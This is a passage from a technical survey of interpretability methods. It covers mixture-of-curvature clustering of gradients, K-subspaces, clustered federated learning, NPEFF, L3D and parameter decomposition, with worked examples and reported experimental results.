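The overall covariance of the mixture is the pooled matrix $F=\sum_k\pi_kF_k$, but higher powers of the gradient can help distinguish rival sets of mechanisms. The average fourth power of the gradient's component along a unit vector $v$ is $3\sum_k\pi_k(v^\top F_kv)^2$. A single Gaussian with the same pooled curvature would give $3(v^\top Fv)^2$, which is smaller unless every cluster has the same curvature along $v$.

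The usual way to fit such a model is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that gradient $n$ came from cluster $k$, called the responsibility:

$$r_{nk}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(g_n;0,F_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(g_n;0,F_j)}.$$

The maximisation step re-estimates each cluster from all the gradients, weighted by their responsibilities:

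$$\pi_k=\frac1N\sum_nr_{nk},\qquad F_k=\frac{\sum_nr_{nk}\,g_ng_n^\top}{\sum_nr_{nk}}.$$

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed gradients under the model. But EM can stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit even though a very different set of clusters would. Comparing the clusters with the pooled matrix won't reveal this, because the averaging identity holds after every maximisation step.

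Suppose we add a noise variance of 0.01 in every direction to the two-weight example and already know both curvature matrices. A gradient of length 1 along the 60-degree line then almost certainly belongs to the rare cluster. A gradient of length 0.1 along the same line has a responsibility of only 14% for the rare cluster, because noise could easily have produced it and 90% of inputs are common.

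### The low-rank version

A full covariance matrix for the smallest Pythia model, with its 19 million weights, has about 180 trillion free entries per cluster. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, give each cluster a low-dimensional subspace plus equal noise in every direction:

$$F_k=W_kW_k^\top+\sigma_k^2I,$$

where $W_k$ has $D$ rows and only $q$ columns. With $q=5$, this takes about 95 million numbers per cluster. The expectation step is unchanged. In the maximisation step, we compute the leading $q$ eigenvectors $U_k$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda_k$ of the responsibility-weighted matrix above, and set

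$$W_k=U_k(\Lambda_k-\sigma_k^2I)^{1/2}R,$$

with $\sigma_k^2$ equal to the average of the remaining eigenvalues. $R$ can be any rotation, so the model determines only the subspace that the columns of $W_k$ span. Tipping and Bishop also describe an iterative version that never forms the $D\times D$ matrix.

They tested the method, with a separate mean for each cluster, by compressing a photograph cut into small blocks. They fitted the model to the left half and measured the error on the right half. The error was 0.071 with one set of four principal components for all blocks and 0.057 with a mixture of 12 such sets. A rival method that assigns each block to exactly one set had an error of 0.062. They suggest that letting a block belong partly to several sets helps because each set then draws on more of the data.

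Gradients would probably not get this benefit, because soft assignments become hard in so many dimensions. The fit of a gradient to cluster $k$ splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

$$g^\top F_k^{-1}g=\sum_{j=1}^q\frac{(u_{kj}\cdot g)^2}{\lambda_{kj}}+\frac{\lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

The noisy gradients from the discussion of small clusters have length 1, with 80% of their squared length in noise. This noise is spread over 19 million dimensions, so its variance is about $4\times10^{-8}$ per dimension. If one cluster's subspace contains 5.01% of a gradient's squared length and another's contains 5.00%, the second term favours the first cluster by a factor of more than $10^{500}$. EM would therefore give nearly every assignment a probability close to 0 or 1 from the first round, even if both subspaces were poor guesses.

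Giving each cluster its own noise variance makes the problem worse. If two clusters have the same subspace but one has a noise variance 1% too high, a typical gradient is more than $10^{200}$ times as likely under the other cluster. The mixture could then sort inputs by the length of their gradients, and so by how confident the network is. Scaling every gradient to length 1 and using one noise variance for all clusters avoids this, but loses the information that short gradients are less reliable. Real gradient noise is not independent across millions of weights, so these factors are exaggerated, but the tendency should remain.

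### K-subspaces

If every assignment is certain, we may as well use hard assignments from the start. The K-subspaces algorithm looks for the partition and the subspaces that leave the least of the gradients unexplained:

$$\min\sum_k\sum_{n\in k}\left\lVert g_n-U_kU_k^\top g_n\right\rVert^2.$$

The method alternates between setting $U_k$ to the leading eigenvectors of cluster $k$'s curvature matrix and assigning each gradient $g_n$ to the cluster with the largest $\lVert U_k^\top g_n\rVert$. With gradients of length 1 and one direction per cluster, this is the same as maximising the average leading eigenvalue, the score that always favours more clusters. Maximising this score is safe here only because we fix $K$ in advance.

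The outcome depends on the start, as the two-weight example illustrates. Each input goes to the nearer of two starting lines:

| Starting lines | Inputs at 0° | Inputs at 60° | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° and 90° | 20° from the first, 90° from the second | 40° from the first, 30° from the second | Correct split |
| 25° and 100° | 25° from the first, 80° from the second | 35° from the first, 40° from the second | All in the first cluster |

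From the first start, the lines move to exactly 0 and 60 degrees at the next update, and the algorithm has finished. From the second, the algorithm puts everything in one cluster.

The result depends on the shares and on whether we keep the empty cluster. Suppose we keep it and leave its line at 100 degrees. With a 90/10 mixture, the first line moves to 3 degrees. The other line is now closer to the rare inputs, so the next round produces the right split. With a 50/50 mixture, the first line moves to 30 degrees, and every input stays assigned to it in all later rounds. If we delete the empty cluster, we lose the rare mechanism in both cases.

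Two lines chosen at random separate the mechanisms in the first round two times out of three, so a few restarts are enough here. With many mechanisms, we can't rely on restarts alone. The first lines are often the gradients of $K$ inputs picked at random. If the $K$ mechanisms are equally common, the chance of picking one input from each is $K!/K^K$, which is 50% for two mechanisms, 0.04% for ten and about one in $10^{172}$ for 400. The algorithm can sometimes recover from a start that misses a few mechanisms.

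Small clusters add a bias towards leaving inputs where they are. Suppose we put 25 of the noisy gradients in a cluster at random, and no two of them share a mechanism. Each has on average 4% of its squared length along the cluster's leading eigenvector, because it helped determine that eigenvector. An input outside the cluster that shares a mechanism with one of the 25 has only about 0.16% of its squared length along the same eigenvector. We can correct for this bias by leaving each input out of its own cluster's curvature when we decide where it belongs.

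### What theory guarantees

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, prove that K-subspaces finds the correct clusters from a good start, in a number of rounds that grows only like $\log\log N$ for $N$ data points. The theorem requires the data to lie exactly in the subspaces and point in random directions within them. The subspaces must not be too closely aligned, and each needs a dimension of at least the order of $\log N$. Two lines at 60 degrees are just far enough apart, but their dimension is too low for the theorem.

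The theorem's definition of a good start is also strict. For two equally large clusters aligned as closely as the theorem allows, the starting partition may misplace only about 12 inputs in 10,000. With 400 clusters of 25 inputs, the starting partition may not misplace any. These limits are probably stricter than necessary, since the algorithm often succeeded from random starts in the experiments, although one run got stuck.

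Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose a starting point. They link every pair of points whose dot product is large in absolute value, then apply spectral clustering to the links. For gradients, this is a version of gradient clustering that ignores the sign of the dot product. On four image collections, K-subspaces put between 72% and 98% of the images in the right group. But these figures are the best of ten runs, and identifying the most accurate run requires the true labels.

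Another method needs no start at all. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, write each point as a combination of the others, using coefficients with the smallest possible total size:

$$\min\sum_{j\ne i}|c_{ij}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i=\sum_{j\neq i}c_{ij}\,g_j.$$

They then link point $i$ to every point with a nonzero coefficient and apply spectral clustering. When a point is written as a combination of other points with coefficients as small as possible, the combination should use only points from its own subspace. They prove that this always happens if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span. Two lines in a plane satisfy this, and so would 400 typical five-dimensional subspaces among 19 million weights.

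A second theorem allows subspaces that are not independent, such as three lines in a plane, provided that they meet only at zero, the angles between them are large enough, and the points are well spread. Even with ideally placed points of length 1, subspaces of dimension $d$ meet the theorem's condition only if the cosine of the smallest angle between them is below $1/\sqrt d$. Lines pass this test at any angle, but five-dimensional subspaces need angles above 63 degrees.

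Wang and colleagues point out that correct links don't guarantee correct clusters. If the 900 identical gradients of the common mechanism were linked only in pairs, every link would be correct, but the cluster would split into 450 clusters. These theorems also assume noise-free data, and gradients are probably very noisy, though other researchers have since extended parts of the theory to noisy data. The method also takes a lot of computation, and it ran out of memory on the largest image collection that Wang and colleagues tried.

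For the mixture model itself, the most relevant result is a theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians in High Dimensions* (Ge, Huang and Kakade, 2015). It covers Gaussians that all have mean zero and differ only in their covariances, which is exactly the mixture-of-curvature model. This case looks hard because every cluster has the same centre. In the worst case, learning a mixture of $K$ Gaussians needs exponentially many samples in $K$, but the theorem shows that such cases are very rare. If we change the covariances slightly at random and the dimension is at least a constant times $K^2$, an algorithm can almost always recover every share and covariance matrix in polynomial time.

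With 400 clusters, $K^2$ is 160,000, so 19 million weights may well be enough dimensions. The number of samples is the greater obstacle, because the number required is polynomial in the dimension and in one over the share of the rarest cluster, and we might have only 10,000 gradients. The theorem shows that a mixture's clusters can be recovered without labels even though its pooled matrix can't identify them. But the algorithm uses higher moments of the data, so the theorem doesn't show that EM would succeed.

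### Clustered federated learning

The alternating approach has worked for whole networks in federated learning, where many devices train a model together without sharing their data. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, assume that the devices fall into $K$ unknown groups, each needing its own model. Their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA) works as follows:

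1. A central server sends all $K$ current models to the devices.
2. Each device picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data and computes a gradient for it.
3. The server updates each model with the gradients from the devices that picked it.

This is K-subspaces with models in place of subspaces and devices in place of inputs. For linear models, Ghosh and colleagues prove that if every starting model is within a quarter of the smallest distance between two true models from its own true model, each round halves the error until it reaches a floor. The floor is higher when the smallest group has a smaller share of the devices. With a stricter condition on the starting models, they prove a similar result for losses that curve upward everywhere, which excludes the losses of neural networks.

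The proof uses fresh data in every round, with separate samples for choosing the group and for updating the model. This removes the kind of bias that made noisy gradients stay in their own clusters. The algorithm did not need fresh data in the experiments, but each device had at least 50 images, and a single input gives us much less evidence for choosing its group.

In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues rotated images of digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and gave each device images with only one rotation. With 4,800 devices and 50 images on each, IFCA reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a single shared model and 63.3% for separate models trained on each device. IFCA also gradually found the right groups. With colour photographs in two orientations, it reached 81.5%, compared with 77.9% for the shared model. However, rotations make very clean clusters. Other researchers had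 found that several methods beat a similar algorithm on handwriting data, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this data may not have very clear clusters.

Later work has focused on initialization. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) argues that the theory depends crucially on a good initialization, which it considers impractical to obtain. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) first clusters the devices with a similarity matrix and then runs IFCA. It seems sensible to do the same for curvature, first clustering the inputs by gradient similarity and then running the alternating updates.

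### Collapse onto a few gradients

The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no upper limit, so the best-fitting model can be useless. Suppose one cluster takes a single gradient $g$ of length 1 and sets its matrix to $gg^\top+\varepsilon I$, while another cluster covers all the other gradients. The density at $g$ is then proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{-(D-1)/2}\,(1+\varepsilon)^{-1/2}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2(1+\varepsilon)}\right),$$

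which goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. With 19 million weights, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the density by a number with about 2.9 million digits. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves in general that the likelihood is unbounded for any set of observations.

Even a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has this problem when there are fewer gradients than weights. The low-rank version has it whenever a cluster contains $q$ gradients or fewer and its noise variance is fitted separately. We can't just reject every model with infinite likelihood, because the correct answer can have infinite likelihood too. It does in the noise-free two-weight example, where every gradient lies exactly on one of two lines.

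EM does not reliably avoid these solutions. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a finding that once EM gets close to one, it moves towards it extremely fast. The paper also warns of spurious local maxima, which have a high but finite likelihood and little practical use. They can be recognized by clusters with a very small share of the data and a very small variance. But a rare mechanism also has a small share of the data, and little variance outside its own subspace, so discarding every such cluster would also remove the mechanisms we most want to find.

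The standard remedies limit how small a variance can get. One remedy caps the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues across all the clusters. As *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023) notes, a cap of 1 forces every cluster to be spherical and the same size. The cap for curvature would have to be very high, because in the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps studied, the largest eigenvalue was about 64,000 times the median of the bulk. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) objects that we have to choose such limits in advance and that the methods it reviews offer no rule of thumb. Penalties on small variances and shrinkage towards the pooled matrix also prevent collapse, but we have to choose their strength too.

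Sharing one noise variance across the clusters seems to be the simplest protection. The variance can't fall to zero unless every gradient fits its cluster's subspace perfectly, so one cluster can't collapse on its own. The problem is milder in K-subspaces because the error can't go below zero, but a cluster still fits perfectly if it has no more gradients than its subspace has dimensions.

### Choosing K

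Both EM and K-subspaces need the number of clusters in advance, and a wrong number can seriously degrade the results. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) ran IFCA on artificial data with five groups but set it to find two. IFCA did much worse than another method that doesn't need the number, although the two had performed comparably when IFCA had the correct number.

Sparse subspace clustering can in principle find the number of clusters. If its graph has no links between subspaces and the points within each subspace are all connected, the number of separate pieces in the graph is the number of clusters. Noisy gradients make links between subspaces likely, and Elhamifar and Vidal recommend other ways to find the number in that case. We also have to choose each cluster's dimension. Wang and colleagues cut the list of eigenvalues at its largest gap, which works only if most of the cluster's points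 already belong together.

A common choice for mixture models is the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for every parameter. In the noisy example with 10,000 gradients, a cluster with one direction has 19 million parameters, so its penalty is about 87 million. With a fixed noise variance, a cluster that captures a single gradient raises the log-likelihood by only about 12 million, so the criterion correctly rejects it. But it also rejects a genuine cluster of 25 gradients, which raises the log-likelihood by about 69 million. A mechanism would need at least 33 inputs to be accepted. The criterion also assumes far more data than parameters, so we have no good reason to trust that threshold.

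### Use on trained networks

No published work, including from 2025 and 2026, appears to fit a mixture-of-curvature model to a trained network. The closest application is by Rai and colleagues, who group examples by how much each of the model's connections contributes to the output, then find a separate circuit for each group. Across four tasks and three language models, the circuits differed in which examples they could reproduce. Rai and colleagues describe the groups as useful hypotheses about which examples rely on different mechanisms. Their method doesn't compute curvature matrices, so it provides little evidence about whether a Gaussian mixture suits the gradients of a real network.

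A similar name in the literature can give the impression that more has been tried. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, also combine several Gaussians based on curvature. A Laplace approximation treats the right weights as uncertain and describes them by a Gaussian around the trained weights, which is narrow where the loss curves sharply. They train several networks independently and average their Gaussians to make the predictions less overconfident:

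$$\sum_m\pi_m\,\mathcal N(\theta;\theta_m,H_m^{-1}).$$

This is a mixture over weight settings $\theta_m$, and each $H_m$ is still a curvature matrix averaged over inputs. The mixture-of-curvature model keeps one setting of the weights and mixes over groups of inputs, so success with a mixture over weight settings isn't evidence that the mixture-of-curvature model works.

A good first test would be multitask sparse parity, where Michaud and colleagues knew the right clusters and ordinary gradient clustering gave the wrong sizes. Each input there belongs to exactly one subtask, as the mixture assumes. Text fits that assumption less well, and soft assignments don't solve the problem. A responsibility of 50% means that an input is equally likely to have come from either of two clusters, not that it uses both. If an input used both mechanisms of the two-weight example equally, its gradient could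 lie at 30 degrees. If the clusters had equal shares, EM would assign half of that input to each, although its gradient lies along neither mechanism, and the next update would pull both estimated directions towards that gradient.

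## Letting one input use several mechanisms

A French sentence about chess probably uses one mechanism for French and another for chess, so no single cluster suits it. Most tokens seem to use several mechanisms in this way, so we can't treat them as exceptions.

Suppose a network has a single output and four perpendicular mechanisms, for French, English, chess and cooking. Every input is a sentence in one of the languages about one of the subjects, and its gradient is the sum of the two corresponding directions, each of length 1. If all four combinations are equally common, we can split the sentences in several ways:

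| Split | Leading eigenvector of a typical cluster | Angle to the nearest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal parts of all four mechanisms | 60° |
| By language | Mostly French, with some chess and cooking | 35° |
| By subject | Mostly chess, with some French and English | 35° |
| By both | Equal parts of French and chess | 45° |

The finest split does worse than the two before it because all the sentences within each of its clusters use the same pair of mechanisms. Splitting by language would work much better with more subjects. With 100 equally common subjects, the leading eigenvector of the French cluster lies less than 6 degrees from the French mechanism. But the other 99 nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so that cluster's eigenvectors can't separate the subjects. To find the subject mechanisms, we would need a second partition of the same sentences.

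### Clustering as one-component sparse coding

Instead of assigning each gradient to a cluster, we can write it as a sum of a few directions from a shared list:

$$g_i\approx\sum_j w_{ij}h_j,\qquad\text{with at most }s\text{ nonzero weights }w_{ij}\text{ for each input }i.$$

Sparse coding looks for the weights and directions that minimize the total squared error. Partitioning the inputs is the special case $s=1$, in which each input uses a single direction and the problem is the same as K-subspaces with one direction per cluster.

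The same is true of curvature matrices. If we approximate each input's Fisher $F_i$ by one matrix $H_j$ from a list, with a weight of exactly 1, the best $H_j$ is the average of the Fishers assigned to it, which is the cluster curvature.

With $s=2$, the four mechanisms in the example reproduce every gradient exactly, but so do many other sets of directions. We can add any vector to both language directions and subtract it from both subject directions without changing any of the sums. This ambiguity goes away if some sentences depend more on the French and others more on the chess. The gradients for each combination of language and subject then span a plane, and we can find the mechanisms where these planes meet.

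Allowing more components per input also makes the search harder. With 400 components, there are 400 ways to assign one to an input and about 10.6 million ways to assign three.

### Non-negative factorisation of per-example Fishers

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, applied this idea to the Fishers of individual inputs. Their method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation, solves

$$\min\sum_i\Big\lVert F_i-\sum_jW_{ij}H_j\Big\rVert^2,\qquad W_{ij}\ge0,$$

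where every component $H_j$ is positive semidefinite and the norm adds up the squared differences of all the entries. They call $H_j$ a pseudo-Fisher, because it is meant to describe the curvature due to one computation. The weight $W_{ij}$ measures how much that computation contributes to the curvature on input $i$.

The method has two versions. The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher, so every input becomes a list of non-negative numbers and the problem becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, which is well studied. The low-rank version uses the whole Fisher and gives each component a single direction, $H_j=h_jh_j^\top$.

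Even the low-rank version never has to build a matrix with one row per weight. If $a_{iy}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$ on input $i$, multiplied by the square root of that probability, then $F_i=\sum_ya_{iy}a_{iy}^\top$. The overlap between an input and a component is therefore

$$h_j^\top F_ih_j=\sum_y(a_{iy}\cdot h_j)^2,$$

which takes one dot product per answer. The overlap between two components is just $(h_j\cdot h_k)^2$. The algorithm alternates between updating the weights with the directions fixed and updating the directions with the weights fixed, much like K-subspaces.

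In early trials, the components mostly fitted a few outliers, probably because those inputs had very large Fishers. Matena and Raffel therefore scaled every Fisher to the same size. To save memory, they also kept only the largest entries of each Fisher, and for tasks with many classes they ignored answers with very low probability.

They ran the low-rank version on two copies of the language model BERT. One classified whether a sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the other detected duplicate questions. They ran the diagonal version on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To interpret a component, they looked at the held-out inputs with the largest weights for it. One component's top inputs were pairs of questions that differed only in location, such as questions about the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune. Another component's top inputs were images of striped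 animals, including zebras, fish and lizards.

#### Perturbing one component

A list of similar-looking inputs doesn't show that the network processes them in the same way, so Matena and Raffel also changed the weights. For a small step $\delta$, the factorisation predicts that the output distribution on input $i$ will change by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{2}\sum_jW_{ij}(h_j\cdot\delta)^2,$$

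where $\alpha_i$ is the size of $F_i$ before scaling. To disrupt component $j$, they stepped along $h_j$ after removing its overlap with the other components, except for those that closely resembled it. They then divided the average change on the component's top 128 inputs by the average change on 10,000 random inputs. The median ratios were:

| Model | Low-rank version | Diagonal version |
|---|---|---|
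| Sentence inference, 3 classes | 7.64 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2.45 | 4.81 |

The effects were clearly selective but far from exclusive. Matena and Raffel suspect the low-rank version did poorly on ImageNet because Fishers for so many classes can have a high rank, so keeping a fixed number of entries approximates them badly. The two versions also needed different kinds of perturbation, so the comparison between them is rough.

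There are two reasons to discount the ratios somewhat. First, for the low-rank version, they tried both adding and subtracting the step and reported whichever gave the higher ratio. Second, any change to the weights affects inputs with large Fishers more. They checked for this and found that the top inputs' Fishers exceeded the average by far too little to explain the ratios in the table.

#### A network compiled from a program

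They also tested the method on a transformer whose algorithm they knew, because they had used a tool called TRACR to compile a hand-written program into its weights. The program read two simplified sentences about "all" or "some" members of a category and decided whether the first entailed the second. They factorised the Fishers of 1,616 inputs and looked for components whose top 128 inputs all shared a concept that the program used. They found 30 such components when they used 32 in total, and 92 when they used 128.

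This is encouraging, but the count doesn't show whether the components covered all of the program's concepts, or whether each $h_j$ pointed to the weights that implemented its concept. A method that grouped inputs by their words might also do well, since many of the concepts would be visible in the words. Matena and Raffel add that a trained network may not work like a compiled one.

In another experiment, they learned 64 extra components on inputs that the inference model got wrong. They judged 48 components in the enlarged set to be tuned to mistakes, but disrupting these one at a time raised accuracy by at least 0.5% in only four cases. They call this mostly a proof of concept.

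#### The cross terms

Non-negative factorisation has a problem with polygenic inputs when there are few classes. Gradients of several mechanisms add up, but their outer products don't. If $b_1$ is the French mechanism and $b_3$ the chess one, the Fisher of a French chess sentence is proportional to

$$(b_1+b_3)(b_1+b_3)^\top=b_1b_1^\top+b_3b_3^\top+b_1b_3^\top+b_3b_1^\top.$$

Components for French and chess supply the first two terms. The last two account for half of the matrix's squared size, and adding more components can't supply them without also adding spurious curvature, because positive semidefinite matrices sum to a rank-one matrix only if each is proportional to it. With two classes, every input's Fisher matrix has rank one, so an exact fit needs a separate component for French chess, which brings us back to clustering by combination.

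The problem is less severe with more classes, because a Fisher can then have a higher rank, and mechanisms that affect different answers come closer to appearing as separate terms. The diagonal version also avoids the problem when mechanisms use different weights, but they often share weights.

In a later version of the paper, Matena and Raffel report results that fit this argument. They tried a method that needs less computation because it factorises only the gradient for the predicted answer, which gives a rank-one matrix for every input. It performed about as well as the full method when there were few classes, but found fewer of the components behind polygenic predictions when there were many classes. The full method found more of these components than gradient clustering or sparse autoencoders.

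### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

We can avoid the cross terms by decomposing the gradients themselves. Chrisman and colleagues do this in L3D, short for Local Loss Landscape Decomposition. They first measure how far the network's output on input $i$ is from a reference output $y_r$, and take the gradient of that divergence $D$ at the trained weights:

$$g_{ir}=\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_r\big).$$

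The reference is the network's output on another input, chosen at random and then held fixed. The output on the same input would be useless as a reference, because the divergence would be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero. They also considered a uniform output and the average output, and all three options seemed to work in early prototypes, but they thought a random input was the least biased choice.

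With squared error, the gradient is proportional to $J_i^\top(f_i-y_r)$, where $J_i$ is the matrix of output derivatives from the Gauss-Newton matrix. It can therefore be large even when the network fits input $i$ perfectly, unlike the gradient of the training loss. Averaging its outer product over many references gives

$$J_i^\top R_iJ_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the average outer product of the output differences. This is a Gauss-Newton matrix with $R_i$ in place of the second derivative of the loss, so L3D draws on much the same information as the curvature methods.

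The decomposition uses an encoder $V^{\text{in}}$ and a decoder $V^{\text{out}}$. Each column of the decoder is a component, meaning a direction in weight space. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pair every input in a batch with a random reference and compute the gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by the encoder to get one coefficient per component.
3. Keep the coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
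4. Multiply by the decoder to get an approximate gradient $\hat g$.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce $\lVert g-\hat g\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$.

In all their experiments, Chrisman and colleagues kept the top 10% of the coefficients across the whole batch, so one input could use more components than another. A component as large as the network would take too much compute to learn, so they restricted each one to a low rank within every weight tensor. They also expected a mechanism that handles only a few features to have a low rank.

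#### Four toy models

They tested L3D on small networks in which only a few input features are active at a time. The error is the length of the missing part of the gradient, relative to the whole gradient:

| What the network computes | Components allowed | Components found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces 5 features after squeezing them through 2 hidden units | 5, of rank 1 | One per feature | 19% |
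| Weighted sums of 10 features | 10, of rank 1 | One per feature | 6.4% |
| Weighted sums of 30 features, in groups of 5 that occur together | 8, of rank 3 | One per group, and 2 unused | Nearly the same at rank 1 as at rank 5 |
| The squares of 5 features | 5, of rank 2 | One per feature | 32% |

The second model is the most relevant here because its mechanisms share weights and their directions aren't perpendicular, so no pooled curvature matrix could return them as eigenvectors. L3D recovered them well enough for Chrisman and colleagues to reconstruct the weights in the sums from the components, with an $r^2$ of 0.92 against the true values.

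They attribute the 19% in the first model to interference between features that are active together. They attribute the 32% in the last model largely to the 10% setting, which with five components allows only half a component per input on average. The first model also had five components, so the setting may have contributed to its 19% too.

They then moved the weights along one component at a time. In the first model, this mainly changed the output for the component's own feature, and a large enough step switched that feature off completely. In the network that squares its inputs, large steps began to affect the other outputs, but still far less than the intended one. That network has four hidden layers, so a local gradient might well have been a poor guide to larger changes.

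All four tests suit the method, since the features are sparse by design and the experimenters knew roughly how many components to allow.

#### A language model and an image classifier

For a more realistic test, they decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With 100 components, the error was 40%. They judged most of the components interpretable. One mattered most after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where the next word is "you". A less literal one mattered where a child's name was likely to follow, as after "Lily and".

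As with gradient clustering, some of these components might reflect a shared output token instead of a shared mechanism. Chrisman and colleagues picked a block in the middle of the network partly to avoid this, but they didn't test whether it worked. An untrained network would be a useful comparison here too.

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one block of MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier. The error was lower, at 23%, but the components were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used. They describe both experiments as preliminary, with little tuning and fairly arbitrary choices of block, rank and number of components.

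They also acknowledge that the approach relies on local gradients, which may misrepresent mechanisms in parts of weight space where the loss is far from convex. The approach looks for mechanisms that only some inputs use, and they are unsure whether a mechanism that every input needs, and that supports the others, should count as a component.

### Parameter decomposition

Another family of methods, parameter decomposition, splits up the weights instead of their gradients. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parts and chooses which parts to use for each input. There are three main versions so far. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) estimated which parts mattered most for an input and kept only those. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) removed the unneeded parts in random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026)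 added a search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_cU_cV_c^\top+\Delta,$$

where every $U_cV_c^\top$ is a subcomponent of rank one and $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. On input $x$, they replace this matrix with

$$W'(x)=\sum_cm_c(x)\,U_cV_c^\top+m_\Delta(x)\,\Delta.$$

A second network, trained at the same time, predicts how important each subcomponent is for the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier $m_c$ can then take any value between that importance and 1, so an unimportant subcomponent may be fully present, partly present or absent. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of zero. Training keeps the output close to the original network's under these removals, and penalises the total importance so that each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.

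Removing a set of subcomponents all at once isn't enough to show that they're unimportant. Two of them might cancel each other on some input, so that removing both has no effect but removing either one alone does. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important in that case.

An advantage over curvature is that these removals can be large, whereas a curvature matrix describes tiny changes to the weights. The parts also have to add up to the network's actual weights, which neither NPEFF nor L3D requires.

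#### What it found in a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They left out the embedding and unembedding weights and provided 38,912 subcomponents for the other 24 matrices. Only about 10,000 of these ended up in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

That is about 8.5 subcomponents per matrix, which looks very different from the one mechanism per token that a partition assumes. But a mechanism can span several matrices, so 205 subcomponents may amount to far fewer mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable already. The problem of choosing clusters therefore remains, but for parts of the weights instead of inputs.

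The subcomponents reproduced the model fairly well. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 when every subcomponent was present and there was no remainder. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance on each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. That is noticeably worse, so the important subcomponents on a token don't account for everything the model does there.

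A harder test was to search for the most harmful combination of removals. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and about 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 for removing every weight matrix completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't withstand every such attack, but this leaves it unclear how much damage is acceptable.

### Going back to chosen inputs

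Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* tries to avoid this by explaining only the inputs that a researcher chooses. This resembles computing curvature on one hand-picked cluster. Running parameter decomposition on those inputs alone would be simplest, but a narrow set of inputs produces activations in only a small subspace, so the subcomponents can do anything outside it without affecting the result. The zero eigenvalues of a small cluster present much the same problem.

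This is why the targeted method also trains on ordinary text, where the remainder $\Delta$, its catch-all component, is always fully present. On the chosen inputs, the training procedure removes whatever amount of $\Delta$ does the most harm, which forces the subcomponents to perform the computation. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of input, which discourages subcomponents that interfere with unrelated text.

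In a toy model with 100 mechanisms, targeting three input features recovered the three corresponding mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. On the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting the style-sheet language CSS took about 7% of the computation and returned 1,638 subcomponents. A network made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language tested.

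Many of the 1,638 subcomponents were also active on other text, so deleting them all would have damaged much more than CSS. Others were more specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Inputs in a CSS cluster would use both kinds of mechanism, and we couldn't tell which were which from the cluster's curvature matrix alone.

The most convincing experiment used a larger model, with 12 blocks, and two lines of Python code that import the libraries numpy and pandas under their usual short names, "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing those subcomponents stopped the model from producing the corresponding short name and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. Without the ordinary text and the remainder, removing any subcomponent had heavy side effects.

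The experimenters then swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model now completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its other predictions stayed largely the same. These were the only pairs they tried, and the training had not optimised for swaps. Short memorised phrases are an easy case, though, as the experimenters acknowledge.

Redundancy is a more general concern. If a network has two mechanisms that each suffice for the same prediction, the penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the remainder. This happened in a toy model built with such redundancy, and there is preliminary evidence of it in the CSS decomposition.

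### Component number, sparsity and rank

None of these methods needs a partition, so we don't have to know in advance which inputs share a mechanism, which avoids the circular argument. But each method needs other assumptions to produce a unique answer, and these concern the same things we had to assume when choosing clusters.

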